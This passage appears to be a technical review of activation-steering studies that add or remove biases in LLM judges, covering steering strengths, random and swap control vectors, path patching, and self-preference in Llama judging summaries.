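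| Citations, unfavourable | 23.84 (31) | 8.94 (15) | 62.36 (30) | 18.3 (25) | 31.2 (27) | 54.7 (28) |
| Revision, unfavourable | 2.19 (7) | 35.53 (31) | 7.70 (18) | 3.9 (20) | 21.8 (29) | 6.5 (24) |
| Identity, unfavourable | 22.50 (30) | 58.20 (31) | 33.00 (28) | – | – | – |
| Length, unfavourable | 12.40 (25) | 53.00 (31) | 8.50 (18) | – | – | – |
| Revision, favourable | 8.80 (22) | 18.40 (31) | 12.00 (25) | – | – | – |

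The strengths for adding a bias are all below 9 at layers 7 to 18 and all above 18 at layers 28 to 31. The main reason is probably that hidden states grow longer with depth, because each block adds its output to the running sum. If all the outputs had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the length of the sum would grow with the square root of the number of blocks.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Before each attention or feed-forward block uses the hidden state, a Llama model divides it by its root mean square, as it does after the last layer. Let H be the length of h, let d be the number of dimensions, and suppose v is at right angles to h. Leaving out the learned weights, the block receives

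√d (h + αv) / √(H² + α²) = √d (u + rv) / √(1 + r²)

where u = h/H is the unit vector along h, and r = α/H. The right-hand side contains α only as part of r. A push of 5 on a state of length 10 therefore has the same effect on the block's input as a push of 50 on a state of length 100, if u and v are the same. This makes α/H a fairer measure of strength than α.

The formula also suggests why strong pushes damage the ranking. The factor 1/√(1 + r²) shrinks everything in the original state, including information about how good the answer is. The factor is 0.98 for r = 0.2, 0.89 for r = 0.5 and 0.45 for r = 2.

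Xu and colleagues plot the average length of the hidden states at each layer but don't list the values or divide their strengths by them. Suppose the lengths were 8 at layer 7 and 120 at layer 31 (invented figures). The two strengths for the reviewer note, 5.00 and 75.75, differ about fifteen-fold, but they would be the same relative to the hidden states, with r = 0.63 for both.

Length can't explain differences in strength within a single layer. At layer 31, the principal component's strength was 75.75 for the reviewer note but 18.40 for the claim of careful revision. Dividing W1 by α gives a shift of about 0.045 points per unit of strength in both cases, so the two vectors were about equally effective. The reviewer note could be pushed further because it has the loosest rank limit of the six cues, while the claim of careful revision has the strictest.

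At layer 15, the classifier's vector for the reviewer note shifted scores by 0.31 points per unit of strength, about seven times as much as the principal component did at layer 31. This could be because hidden states are shorter at layer 15 or because the remaining layers respond more strongly. Dividing the strength by H, the length of the hidden states, would help separate these explanations.

At late layers, the principal component often needed two to three times the strength of the geometric median, which is puzzling because the two vectors had a cosine of 0.93 at layer 25. At that cosine, a push of 20 along the principal component includes a push of 18.6 along the geometric median. If the geometric median reaches a limit at 10, the principal component should normally reach it well before 20. Perhaps the vectors diverge in the last layers, or the part of the push at right angles to the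 geometric median offsets some of the damage.

Another useful unit of strength is the average distance that the cue itself moves the hidden state along v. A strength above 1 then means that steering moves the state further than the cue does on average. A correction has to undo the cue's shift, so one unit in the opposite direction is a natural starting point.

### Undoing a bias: when more strength makes things worse

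For corrections, the objective that Xu and colleagues print still maximises a distance, now the distance from the clean scores. Taken literally, this would make the scores as wrong as possible. Their appendix gives the measure they evidently meant:

reduction = 1 − W1(corrected scores, clean scores) / W1(cued scores, clean scores)

A reduction of 1 means the corrected scores have the same distribution as the clean ones. A reduction of 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the correction made things worse.

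A single strength can't be right for inputs that the cue displaced by different amounts. Suppose a cue moved two inputs by 10 and 40 units along v. Subtracting 25 from both leaves them at −15 and +15 relative to their clean positions. The input that was 10 units off is now 15 units off on the other side. In general, the mean squared error after subtracting α is

variance of the displacements + (mean displacement − α)²

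which is 225 + (25 − α)² in this example. Tuning α can remove only the second term.

Suppose that moving 10 units along v lowers a score by one point, and that answer A's score has fallen from 6 to 5 and answer B's from 8 to 4. Subtracting 25 units raises both scores by 2.5 points.

| | Clean | Cued | After subtracting 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Answer B | 8 | 4 | 6.5 |
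| Mean score | 7 | 4.5 | 7 |
| W1 from the clean scores | | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average error per answer | | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The mean is right again, and W1 fell by 80%. But the average error per answer fell by only 40%, and A still ranks above B, although B had the higher clean score. W1 overstates the improvement because it compares only the distributions of scores, so A's high score can be matched to B's high clean score. The average error per answer avoids this problem and requires no extra runs, since paired data already include every answer's clean score.

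The search is also less suitable for corrections than for adding a bias. Xu and colleagues use the same procedure for both, choosing from the last 5 units of strength before a limit fails, on the assumption that more strength is better up to that point. If the best correction is at 25 but the limits hold up to 60, the procedure will give a strength between 55 and 60. The search could also stop too early, because the rank correlation with the clean scores should rise at first as a correction takes effect, so it may be below its limit at α = 1 and above it later.

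Some evidence suggests that overshooting was not a serious problem on average. Xu and colleagues repeated the corrections with a stricter rank limit of 0.85, which would normally require a gentler push. The reduction fell from 62% to 42% for citations, from 61% to 38% for reviewers and from 52% to 45% for revision. If the original strengths had been far too high, gentler pushes should have improved the correction. Individual answers may still have overshot, as answer A does in the example.

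They also corrected only cued inputs whose scores had dropped by at least two points. Someone using a judge in practice doesn't know which inputs these are. In the example, subtracting 25 units from a clean input would raise its score by 2.5 points, even though its score had never dropped.

### Moving the projection to a chosen value

Instead of moving every hidden state by the same distance, a researcher can move every state to the same position along v. Projection removal sets this position to zero:

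h′ = h − (h · v)v

Zero is often the wrong target, because clean states may lie far from it. Suppose two clean states have projections of 25 and 35, and the cue moves them by 10 and 40 units, to 35 and 75. Projection removal takes both to 0, which may be further along v than any clean state lies. A better target is the average projection of the clean states, m, which is 30 here:

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

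Both states land on 30, each 5 units from its clean position. Subtracting 25 would have left them at 10 and 50, each 15 units off. The reset also changes inputs without a cue less, because it moves a clean state only by that state's distance from the mean.

However, the reset removes every difference along v, including those between clean inputs. A vector fitted to pairs in which the score falls tends to point towards lower digits, so some of these differences probably reflect how good the answers are. Giving every input the same value along v would pull good and bad answers towards the same score.

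A compromise is to make the new projection a linear function of the current one. If p = h · v, the researcher changes it to a + bp:

h′ = h + (a + bp − p)v

Subtracting a constant α corresponds to b = 1 and a = −α, projection removal to a = b = 0, and the reset to b = 0 and a = m. With paired inputs, we can estimate a and b by an ordinary regression of the clean projections on the cued ones. In the example, b = 0.25 and a = 16.25 return the states to exactly 25 and 35, because the line has only two points to fit. With hundreds of pairs, some error would remain, but the mean squared error along v on the training data can't be larger than with any of the simpler methods. Adding clean inputs to the regression would limit how far the correction moves them.

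Xu and colleagues mention LEACE, a related method, as an alternative they didn't test. It makes the smallest change to the hidden states that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept. For a judge, the choice of concept matters a lot, because removing the information that a note is present is different from removing the note's effect on the score.

### Strengths that depend on the input

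Other methods first estimate whether an input needs correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025, CAST and MERA, and proposes a third, DSAS.

CAST makes a yes-or-no decision. It compares the hidden state with a vector c that represents the condition for steering, and intervenes only if their cosine exceeds a threshold τ:

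strength = α if cos(h, c) > τ, otherwise 0

FairSteer, described earlier, is similar but uses a classifier to decide which inputs to correct. If the classifier is accurate, clean inputs are left alone, but every corrected input still gets the same push.

MERA adjusts the size of the push. It starts from a linear classifier that separates unwanted states from wanted ones, and makes the push proportional to the state's distance from the classifier's boundary:

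distance = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖

A cross-validated margin determines how far to push each state. Suppose the clean states lie at 0 and the boundary at 5. States at 10 and 40 then need pushes of 5 and 35 to reach the boundary, which leaves both 5 units from their clean positions. This resembles the reset, except that it does not move states already on the clean side of the boundary.

DSAS works with any steering method. If T(h) is the fully steered state, DSAS mixes it with the original:

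h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

The gate g(h) is a probability from a logistic classifier. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one classifier per layer to separate inputs with unwanted behaviour from neutral ones. They average each input's hidden states over its tokens because they have no labels for individual tokens. Before training, they reduce the number of dimensions, since a classifier with few examples could otherwise use noise to separate them. When the language model runs, the gate sets a separate strength for each token.

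For the subtraction T(h) = h − αv, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − g(h)αv

With α = 25, a clean state with g = 0.02 moves by only 0.5 units. If the cued states displaced by 10 and 40 have gates of 0.95 and 0.99, they move by 23.75 and 24.75. The gate keeps the clean state nearly in place but barely adjusts for the unequal displacements, because it measures how confidently the classifier recognises the unwanted group, which need not match how far the cue moved the state.

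A gate also helps when researchers steer at several layers. If the push at an early layer has already moved a state towards the neutral group, the gates at later layers are smaller, which reduces the risk that the pushes add up to an overcorrection.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS reduced toxicity more than CAST and MERA while preserving more of the model's performance. Scores are harder to steer in one respect, because a score can easily end up too high, whereas text can hardly be too free of toxicity.

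A gate for a judge would also need the right training labels. Many cues leave the score unchanged, so a gate trained to detect cues would push those inputs too and introduce errors. Training the gate to predict the size of the score drop would be better, but that is a harder task.

### Strengths in other studies

Gupta and colleagues use steering to correct multiple-choice answers. They measure recovery, the share of flipped answers that become correct again, and preservation, the share of correct answers that had not flipped and stay correct under steering. For each model, they pick the α with the highest average recovery among those with at least 90% preservation.

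| Model | Chosen α | Recovery | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% |

The rule checks each answer separately, so an overshoot on one can't offset an undershoot on another, as it can with W1. A version for scores could count how many cued answers return to within one point of their clean score, and how many clean scores move by at most one point.

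The grid of strengths was too coarse to find the best values. Gupta and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and three of the five chosen strengths lie at an end of this range. At the chosen strength of 0.1, preservation for Llama-3.1-8B was more than 6 points above the limit, so a strength between 0.1 and 0.25 would probably have recovered more answers. Gemma-2-9B preserved 97.7% at the highest strength tried and might have tolerated a higher one. The preservation limit greatly affects recovery. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B at α = 0.5, recovery averaged 29%, about four times as high as at the chosen strength.

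Huang and colleagues searched from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. They looked for settings that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting reduces the bias more without a greater loss of capability. Several settings can usually meet this condition at once, so researchers still have to choose among them. The chosen strengths were:

| Type of bias | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 2.6 | 3.0 |
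| Information processing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Social | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Response | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Three of the eight values lie at the upper end of the search, so a higher strength might have met the same criterion. The size of the effect is also unclear. Huang and colleagues report that each increase of 0.1 in α lowered the bias score by 0.068. Over the whole range of α, that would be a fall of 2.04, but the bias score only runs from 0 to 1. A fall of 0.068 per whole unit of α would fit within those limits.

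One study steers a judge at strengths up to 75.75, while another uses a strength of 0.1 on a model of the same family and size that answers multiple-choice questions. These strengths aren't directly comparable because α multiplies a different kind of vector in each study, so they don't show that a judge needs far more steering.

Xu and colleagues scale the vector at a single layer to length 1, so α = 5 moves the hidden state by 5 units. Gupta and colleagues join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and scale that to length 1. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B contributed equally, each layer's part would have length 1/√32, or about 0.18, and α = 0.1 would move each layer's state by only 0.018 units. They don't specify whether they rescale each part to length 1 before steering, which would raise the movement to 0.1 units per layer. These movements also add up across layers. If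 we ignore how the layers respond, the total would be between 0.1 and 0.57 units without rescaling and between 0.57 and 3.2 units with it, depending on how closely the layers' vectors align.

Huang and colleagues define their vector in the main text as the difference between two means, whatever its length, but in an appendix they say that they scaled it to length 1. If the difference had length 5, α = 3 would mean a push of 15 units under the first definition and 3 under the second. They also steer every token, so the later layers receive an altered version of the whole prompt.

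| Study | Length of the vector | Where it acts | Chosen α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | One layer | 2.19 to 75.75 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1 over all layers together | Last token, every layer | 0.1 to 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, or the length of the mean difference | All tokens, one layer | 0.3 to 3.0 |

Converting every α to a distance would make strengths only partly comparable, because hidden states also differ in length between models. This difference may explain some of the eighty-fold range in the strengths that Gupta and colleagues chose with a single method. To make strengths comparable, researchers would need to divide the distance by the hidden state's average length and report the result, α‖v‖/‖h‖, for every layer they steer.

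## Steering experiments and their control directions

A direction can predict a bias without causing it. Suppose the note about disapproving reviewers moves the last token's hidden state by (3, 1) at some layer. The first dimension represents the presence of a note, and the later layers don't use it to produce the score. Only the second lowers the score. A probe along (1, 0) separates cued inputs from clean ones well because they differ most in that dimension, but adding (1, 0) to a clean state doesn't change the score.

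The full difference, scaled to length 1, is (0.95, 0.32). Adding this vector lowers the score, though only because of its second entry. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that some part of the vector affects the score, but the rest may have no effect.

Researchers can add the vector to clean inputs to test whether the change in the hidden state is enough to lower a score when there is no note. They can also subtract it from cued inputs to test whether reversing the change restores the score. Xu and colleagues treat success in both tests as their main evidence that the bias direction is causal.

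The second result adds less evidence than it seems to, because if scores change roughly in proportion to how much of a vector is added, any vector that lowers them when added will raise them when subtracted, whatever it represents. After the last layer, even w_4 − w_6, which contains no information about any cue, could pass both tests.

### Adding and subtracting the vector

Xu and colleagues added vectors for six cues to clean inputs of Llama-3.1-8B. For each cue, they compared the best steering setting with the cue as written and with a strengthened version. To strengthen the cues, they tried other percentages in the reviewer note, repeated the "citation needed" marks and rewrote text more aggressively. Among the versions that preserved the ranking at least as well as steering did, they kept the one with the largest shift. The table gives the W1 distance from the clean scores.

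| Cue | As written | Strengthened | Best vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 1.66 | 2.18 | 3.43 |
| Identity, unfavourable | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.65 |
| Citations, unfavourable | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.62 |
| Length, unfavourable | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.46 |
| Revision, unfavourable | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Revision, favourable | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The steering vectors moved scores 45–60% further than even the strengthened cues. This larger effect is only weak evidence that steering reproduces the bias, because the vectors may be doing something that the cues don't.

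The rankings support the same conclusion. For four of the six cues, the best vector preserved the order of the answers better than the written cue did, although it moved the scores about twice as far. With citations, for example, the rank correlation was 0.78 for steering and 0.70 for the cue. Steering that lowers every score by a similar amount would preserve the order, whereas a written cue lowers some scores a lot and leaves others unchanged. A researcher could check this by correlating, across answers, the score changes from steering with those from the cue. If steering reproduces the bias, it should lower the scores of the same answers that the cue does.

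For the reverse test, Xu and colleagues subtracted vectors from cued inputs whose scores had dropped by at least two points. The table shows how much of the W1 distance to the clean scores each correction removed, and the rank correlation with the clean scores after the correction.

| Cue | Removed by steering | Removed by rewriting | Correlation after steering | Correlation after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
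| Citations | 62% | 11% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reviewers | 61% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Revision | 52% | 15% | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The correction is substantial but far from complete. Every input in this test had lost at least two points, so W1 was at least 2 before the correction. Removing 62% of that leaves at least 0.76 points, and removing 52% leaves at least 0.96. The remaining error is about as large as the drop a typical unfavourable cue causes.

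Gupta and colleagues also steered in both directions. Subtracting their vector lowered the rate at which models gave the suggested wrong answer by up to 42 percentage points, while adding it raised the rate by at most 7. The prompts apparently already contained the cues, so adding the vector could only strengthen an existing bias, which may have had less room to grow.

### Rewriting is a weak comparison

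In the rewriting correction, a language model paraphrases the cued answer. For the reviewer note, it is told to remove the claim about reviewers and keep the answer.

Deleting the added text would work far better. The reviewer and revision cues are each a single sentence in square brackets after an unchanged answer, and the citation cue is a set of inserted marks plus a similar sentence. A short program could delete all of these and restore the clean input exactly. With greedy decoding, the judge would then give the clean score, removing 100% of the distance.

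Xu and colleagues' steering correction requires knowing which cue an input contains, although they reject deletion because someone using a judge in practice wouldn't know this. They chose the vector, layer and strength for each cue, and they applied the correction only to inputs whose scores they knew had dropped. The rewriting instruction for the reviewer note also specifies which cue to look for.

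The low figures for rewriting are surprising, because a model that removed the note and left the answer alone would have restored almost every score. The rewriting model must often have left part of the cue in place or changed the answer in ways that affected the score. Steering therefore did better than a poor rewriter, which is weak evidence of how it compares with a good text-based correction. Shortened answers would make a fairer test, because there is nothing to delete, but the correction experiments don't include them.

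### Random directions

To test whether any large change to the activations would disturb the scores, Xu and colleagues replaced the best vector for each cue with each of five random unit vectors, at the same layer and strength. For four cues, they also tried the vectors of other cues. All figures are W1 distances from the clean scores.

| Cue | Best vector | Random, mean | Random, largest | Other cues' vectors, mean |
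|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, unfavourable | 3.43 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Identity, unfavourable | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Citations, unfavourable | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Length, unfavourable | 1.46 | 0.19 | 0.32 | – |
| Revision, unfavourable | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Revision, favourable | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 | – |

The random vectors barely moved the scores, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.95 or higher. This rules out the account in which the fitted vectors work only because they are long. They moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as the random average. (Xu and colleagues describe the gap as at least an order of magnitude at every layer, but only the reviewer note reaches a factor of ten, and the 30 draws they report all come from layers 30 and 31.)

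A random vector is also least likely to have an effect at those two layers, because almost no processing remains for it to disrupt. After layer 31, it can change the lead of "6" over "5" only through its cosine with w_6 − w_5, which is typically about 0.016. A vector with a cosine of just 0.16 would change the lead ten times as much. So almost any vector that favours lower digits would have a larger effect here than the random ones, even if it contained no information about the cue.

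Matching the strength favours the fitted vectors in another way, because Xu and colleagues tuned each strength to the fitted vector's limits. The random vectors were nowhere near those limits, so the same rule would have allowed them much higher strengths.

A fairer control vector would do as much damage to the model as the steering vector does, instead of having the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of steering with mean differences, matches vectors by how much they change the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts. On held-out data, the fitted vectors had a mean gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the controls stayed near zero. Controls of equal length and controls fitted to shuffled labels gave the same result. A judge's bias vector might well pass this test too, but a control matched only on length can't show that.

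The published results for random vectors also cover only adding a vector to clean inputs, although Xu and colleagues describe the control as covering corrections too. A correction can't reduce the distance to the clean scores by more than it moves the cued scores. If random vectors move cued scores by an average of at most 0.31 points, as they did clean scores, they can remove no more than about 15% of a distance of at least 2 points. Random vectors are therefore unlikely to explain a reduction of 52–62%.

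### Vectors from other cues

The swap control replaces one cue's vector with another's. It tests whether every fitted vector simply encodes a lower score, a possibility that random vectors can't rule out. If so, the vector for missing citations should work about as well as the reviewer vector when substituted for it. If each cue had a completely separate direction, the substituted vector should do no better than a random one. The results fall between these predictions. Vectors from other cues moved scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, about three to four times as far as random vectors but less than half as far as the cue's own vector.

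In the published comparison, the figures for three of the cues come from the first principal component at layer 31, but the 1.62 for citations comes from the classifier's vector at layer 30. The caption is therefore wrong to give the first principal component and layer 31 as the source of all the figures. For citations, the best listed setting of the principal component was at layer 15, with a W1 of only 0.84. If the swaps for citations used layer 31, there is no matching figure to compare with their average of 0.71.

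The other three cues still provide evidence against a single shared direction. Dividing W1 by the strength gives 0.045 points per unit for the reviewer vector, 0.046 for identity and 0.032 for revision. If the vectors all worked through one direction for lower scores and differed only in how much of it they contained, then at the reviewer setting's strength of 75.75 the identity vector should move scores by about 3.45 points and the revision vector by 2.41. Even if the citation vector did nothing, these three vectors would average almost 2 points, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.38. The same calculation predicts that the other three vectors would average at least 1.50 points at the identity setting and 1.08 at the revision setting, where the measured values were 1.04 and 0.51.

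This assumes that the shift is proportional to the strength and that the two sets of figures come from comparable inputs. The second assumption is doubtful, because the swaps apparently used only questions where the original cue had moved the score by at least two points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that each vector has a part specific to its cue. But at layer 31, no later layers remain to use information about reviewers or extremists, so the specific part may only be a preference for certain digits. One vector might favour "2" and another "4", for example because the cues caused drops of different sizes. The swap results are therefore evidence against a single "lower score" direction, but not against several such directions. Repeating the swaps at layer 15, where the classifier's reviewer vector works, would test their conclusion better.

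Gupta and colleagues ran a similar swap while correcting answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that much more of the effect carried over. The figures are the shares of flipped answers that became correct again at the steering strength that recovered the most answers.

| Model | The bias's own vector | Another bias's vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 21.9% | 0.8% |
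| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 13.3% | 4.4% |

They also checked whether their vectors merely favoured certain answer letters. They refitted the vectors on subsets in which every suggested letter appeared equally often among the flipped inputs and every correct letter equally often among the resisted ones. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and the new vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with the old ones. A study of judges could similarly check whether its vector merely favours low digits by refitting it on cued and clean inputs that all received the same score, such as 4. The two groups would then not differ in score, so the new vector should not point towards low digits.

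### When random vectors work just as well

In *CogBias*, the fitted vectors did no better than random ones. Huang and colleagues drew 100 random vectors, scaled them to the length of the fitted ones and subtracted them at a strength of 1.5. They measured the change in the share of biased answers on 50 test inputs for each type of bias.

| Type of bias | Llama, fitted | Llama, random | Qwen, fitted | Qwen, random |
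|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Vectors at right angles to the fitted ones did about equally well, but this result adds little because random vectors are already almost at right angles to them. Using a vector fitted to a different type of bias made no detectable difference either. The share of biased answers fell by 0.14 with the matching vector and by 0.13 with a vector for another type (p = 0.61).

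In Huang and colleagues' results, the random vectors did better than the fitted ones in three of the eight comparisons, and the averages, 0.120 and 0.113, differ by only 0.7 percentage points. These figures don't support their claim that the fitted vectors consistently did better, by 1.6% overall, which they take as a sign that the vectors capture something about the biases.

The experiment is too small to show that the vectors are equally good. With 50 inputs, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a single comparison could easily miss a real 10-point advantage. But all eight pairs are close, so the simplest explanation is that most of the reduction came from disturbing the model.

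### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. Before steering, Llama and Qwen chose the first option in about 77% of the opinion questions used to study response bias. A model that answered at random would choose it in 37%, so steering that left a model unable to answer the questions would also appear to remove its bias.

Gupta and colleagues set a harder test by requiring the steered model to preserve 90% of its correct answers, which it couldn't do by guessing at random. At the strengths that met this requirement, the fitted vectors recovered 7–20% of flipped answers, while random vectors recovered about 0.2–4.7%.

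But the random vectors in Xu and colleagues' experiment really were close to harmless, and the choice of measure doesn't explain their small effect. W1 counts movement in any direction, so it would normally rise if the vectors disturbed the judge, and the ranking would get worse too.

The choice of layer probably explains this. Xu and colleagues added their random vectors at the last two layers, while Huang and colleagues steered in the first 16 of 80 layers and at every token. An early disturbance passes through more than 60 later layers, each of which can make it worse.

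The scale of the push could matter as much. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length, but Huang and colleagues didn't. A strength of 1.5 is much smaller than 75.75, but if the early hidden states had a length of 1, it would still shrink everything already in the state to 55% of its size after normalisation. It is uncertain whether this broke the models, because Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on simple questions fell to zero at a strength of 1, but elsewhere they list Qwen as keeping 60% accuracy at 2.2.

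Gupta and colleagues applied random vectors at every layer, including the early ones, though only on the last token. On Llama-3.1-8B at α = 0.5, the fitted vectors recovered between 16% and 45% of flipped answers in each of 24 combinations of bias and dataset, while the random vectors, one per combination, never recovered more than 3%. So steering away from the last layers doesn't by itself make random vectors effective. This is better evidence that the effect depends on the specific direction than the larger shifts in Xu and colleagues' study, although it concerns multiple-choice answers and not scores.

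No one has varied the measure, scale and layer separately, so we can't say how much each contributes. The biases in *CogBias* may also have no useful direction. A good test would repeat Huang and colleagues' random control at layer 40, on the last token only, with strengths relative to the hidden state's length and a measure that rewards only correct answers. For judges, the most useful addition would be a control with random vectors at layer 15.

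### Controls that are still missing

None of these experiments compares a judge's bias vector with a vector for real differences in quality. To fit a quality vector, a researcher could take a correct and an incorrect answer to each of several hundred questions, without any cues, subtract the correct answer's hidden state from the incorrect one's, and average the differences. Scaling the average to length 1 gives a vector q that points towards worse answers, so adding it should lower scores. If q has a high cosine similarity with the bias vector v, then v may work mostly by making answers look bad, and subtracting v would also raise the scores of answers that really are bad.

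Steering with what remains after removing q would separate the two:

v_rest = v − (v · q)q

If v and q are unit vectors and v · q is 0.6, subtracting the q component from v leaves a vector of length 0.8, which needs to be rescaled to length 1 before its effect is compared with that of v. If the rescaled vector still lowers scores as much as v does, the effect doesn't depend on q.

Xu and colleagues argue that the bias direction doesn't represent low quality in general, because clean and cued hidden states overlap along the top principal components, which account for over 80% of the variance. But the overlap shows only that the cue moves states along directions with little overall variation. The difference between good and bad answers could also lie along such directions.

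The random vectors should also resemble real hidden states more closely. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others, so a vector drawn uniformly from all directions mostly points where the states rarely go. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to test claims about steering, adds two alternatives. One draws random combinations of the eight directions in which hidden states vary most. The other keeps the paired differences but flips the sign of each one at random before averaging:

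v = (1/n) Σ ε_i Δ_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The sign flips remove the consistent shift from clean to cued while keeping the same pairs and fitting method, but they don't always remove the original direction. If every difference were (1, 0), any nonzero average after the flips, scaled to length 1, would be either the fitted vector or its opposite. A large effect from this control is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the cosine between the control vector and the fitted vector.

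Even with all these controls, steering would show only that changing the hidden state along v is sufficient to change the score. The note itself might lower the score through a different path in the model. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only sufficiency, and they name path patching as a way to test which path the note's effect takes.

In path patching, a researcher runs the judge on the clean and the cued input and stores what each component computes. The researcher then reruns the cued input, but replaces the signal that one component passes to another with its value from the clean run, leaving the other connections alone. For example, if the note's effect disappears when the feed-forward block at layer 18 receives the clean output of one attention head at layer 12, the effect must depend on that connection. By repeating this for many connections, the researcher can trace how the note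 changes the score.

A simpler version tests only the bias direction. It gives the cued state the same projection onto v as its clean partner and leaves the rest of the state as it was:

h′ = h_cued − ((h_cued − h_clean) · v)v

Suppose the note normally lowers the average score by 1.6 points. If this change reduces the drop to 0.4, most of the note's effect depends on v at that layer. If the drop is still 1.5, the note mostly lowers the score in some other way, even though steering along v can change the score.

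## Side effects: what else steering changes

Subtracting a bias direction can change fair verdicts as well as biased ones. It helps only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong, and measuring bias alone can't show whether it does. A steered model may also look less biased only because it has stopped answering.

### Self-preference: repairing wrong verdicts and breaking right ones

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It is harder to test than the effect of a reviewer note, because the judge's own text may be better. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B away from it. Llama and GPT-3.5 summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary of each pair. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on the same pairs, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct verdict.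 They showed each pair in both orders and dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict.

They then sorted Llama's verdicts into three test groups:

- **Biased:** Llama chose its own summary, but the panel preferred GPT-3.5's.
- **Deserved:** Llama and the panel both preferred Llama's summary.
- **Agreed on the other:** Llama and the panel both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

An ideal correction would flip every verdict in the biased group and none in the others.

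The researchers fitted two kinds of vector. One is the difference between the mean hidden states for unbiased and biased verdicts. They trained the other by gradient descent so that adding it makes Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary on examples where Llama had been biased. They fitted each kind with prompts that labelled each summary's author and with prompts that hid the author. For comparison, they tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. The table gives the share of verdicts each method flipped.

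| Method | Biased | Deserved | Agreed on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Mean difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Gradient descent, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Gradient descent, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

The mean-difference vectors mostly made Llama vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. They flipped almost all the biased verdicts, but also most of the deserved ones. A judge that always voted for the other model's summary would flip 100% of the biased verdicts, 100% of the deserved ones and 0% of those that already favored the other model, which is close to these results.

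Suppose 100 verdicts include 20 biased ones, 40 deserved ones and 40 where both sides agreed on the other summary (these proportions are invented). Llama starts with 80 correct verdicts. The mean-difference vector with labelled authors corrects about 19 of the biased verdicts but makes 45 correct ones wrong, which leaves 54 correct. DPO corrects only 10 but makes only 8 wrong, so it gives the better judge, with 82 correct.

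The training examples probably explain much of this difference. GPT-3.5's summary was the right choice in every example used for gradient descent, so the vector could succeed by always favouring it, whereas DPO used examples from all three groups. A better contrast for a steering vector would compare biased verdicts with deserved ones, because Llama chose its own summary in both and the vector couldn't simply represent that choice.

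If the figures for the warning are all flip rates, it changed every deserved vote for Llama's own summary but no undeserved ones, which is unlikely. The last two figures in that row are more likely the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, which would mean the warning did almost nothing. The same may be true of the gradient-descent vector with labelled authors.

The labels are also least reliable for the biased verdicts, which matter most here. The panel agreed with human raters on 84.7% of the verdicts labelled deserved and 90.5% of those where Llama and the panel had both chosen GPT-3.5's summary, but on only 43.8% of those labelled biased. If the human raters always had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in the other 56.2% of the supposedly biased cases. Flipping 97% of these verdicts at random would then lower Llama's agreement with people from 56% to 44%.

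### Poor judgment mistaken for self-preference

Some of the same researchers later questioned how much of this behaviour is self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also judge answers to it badly. It might vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and vote just as often for another model's wrong answer.

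They tested this by replacing the author. For each question where the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model whose answer was also worse than the reference. The judge then compared that answer with the same reference. The measure of self-preference is

excess = P(vote for its own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

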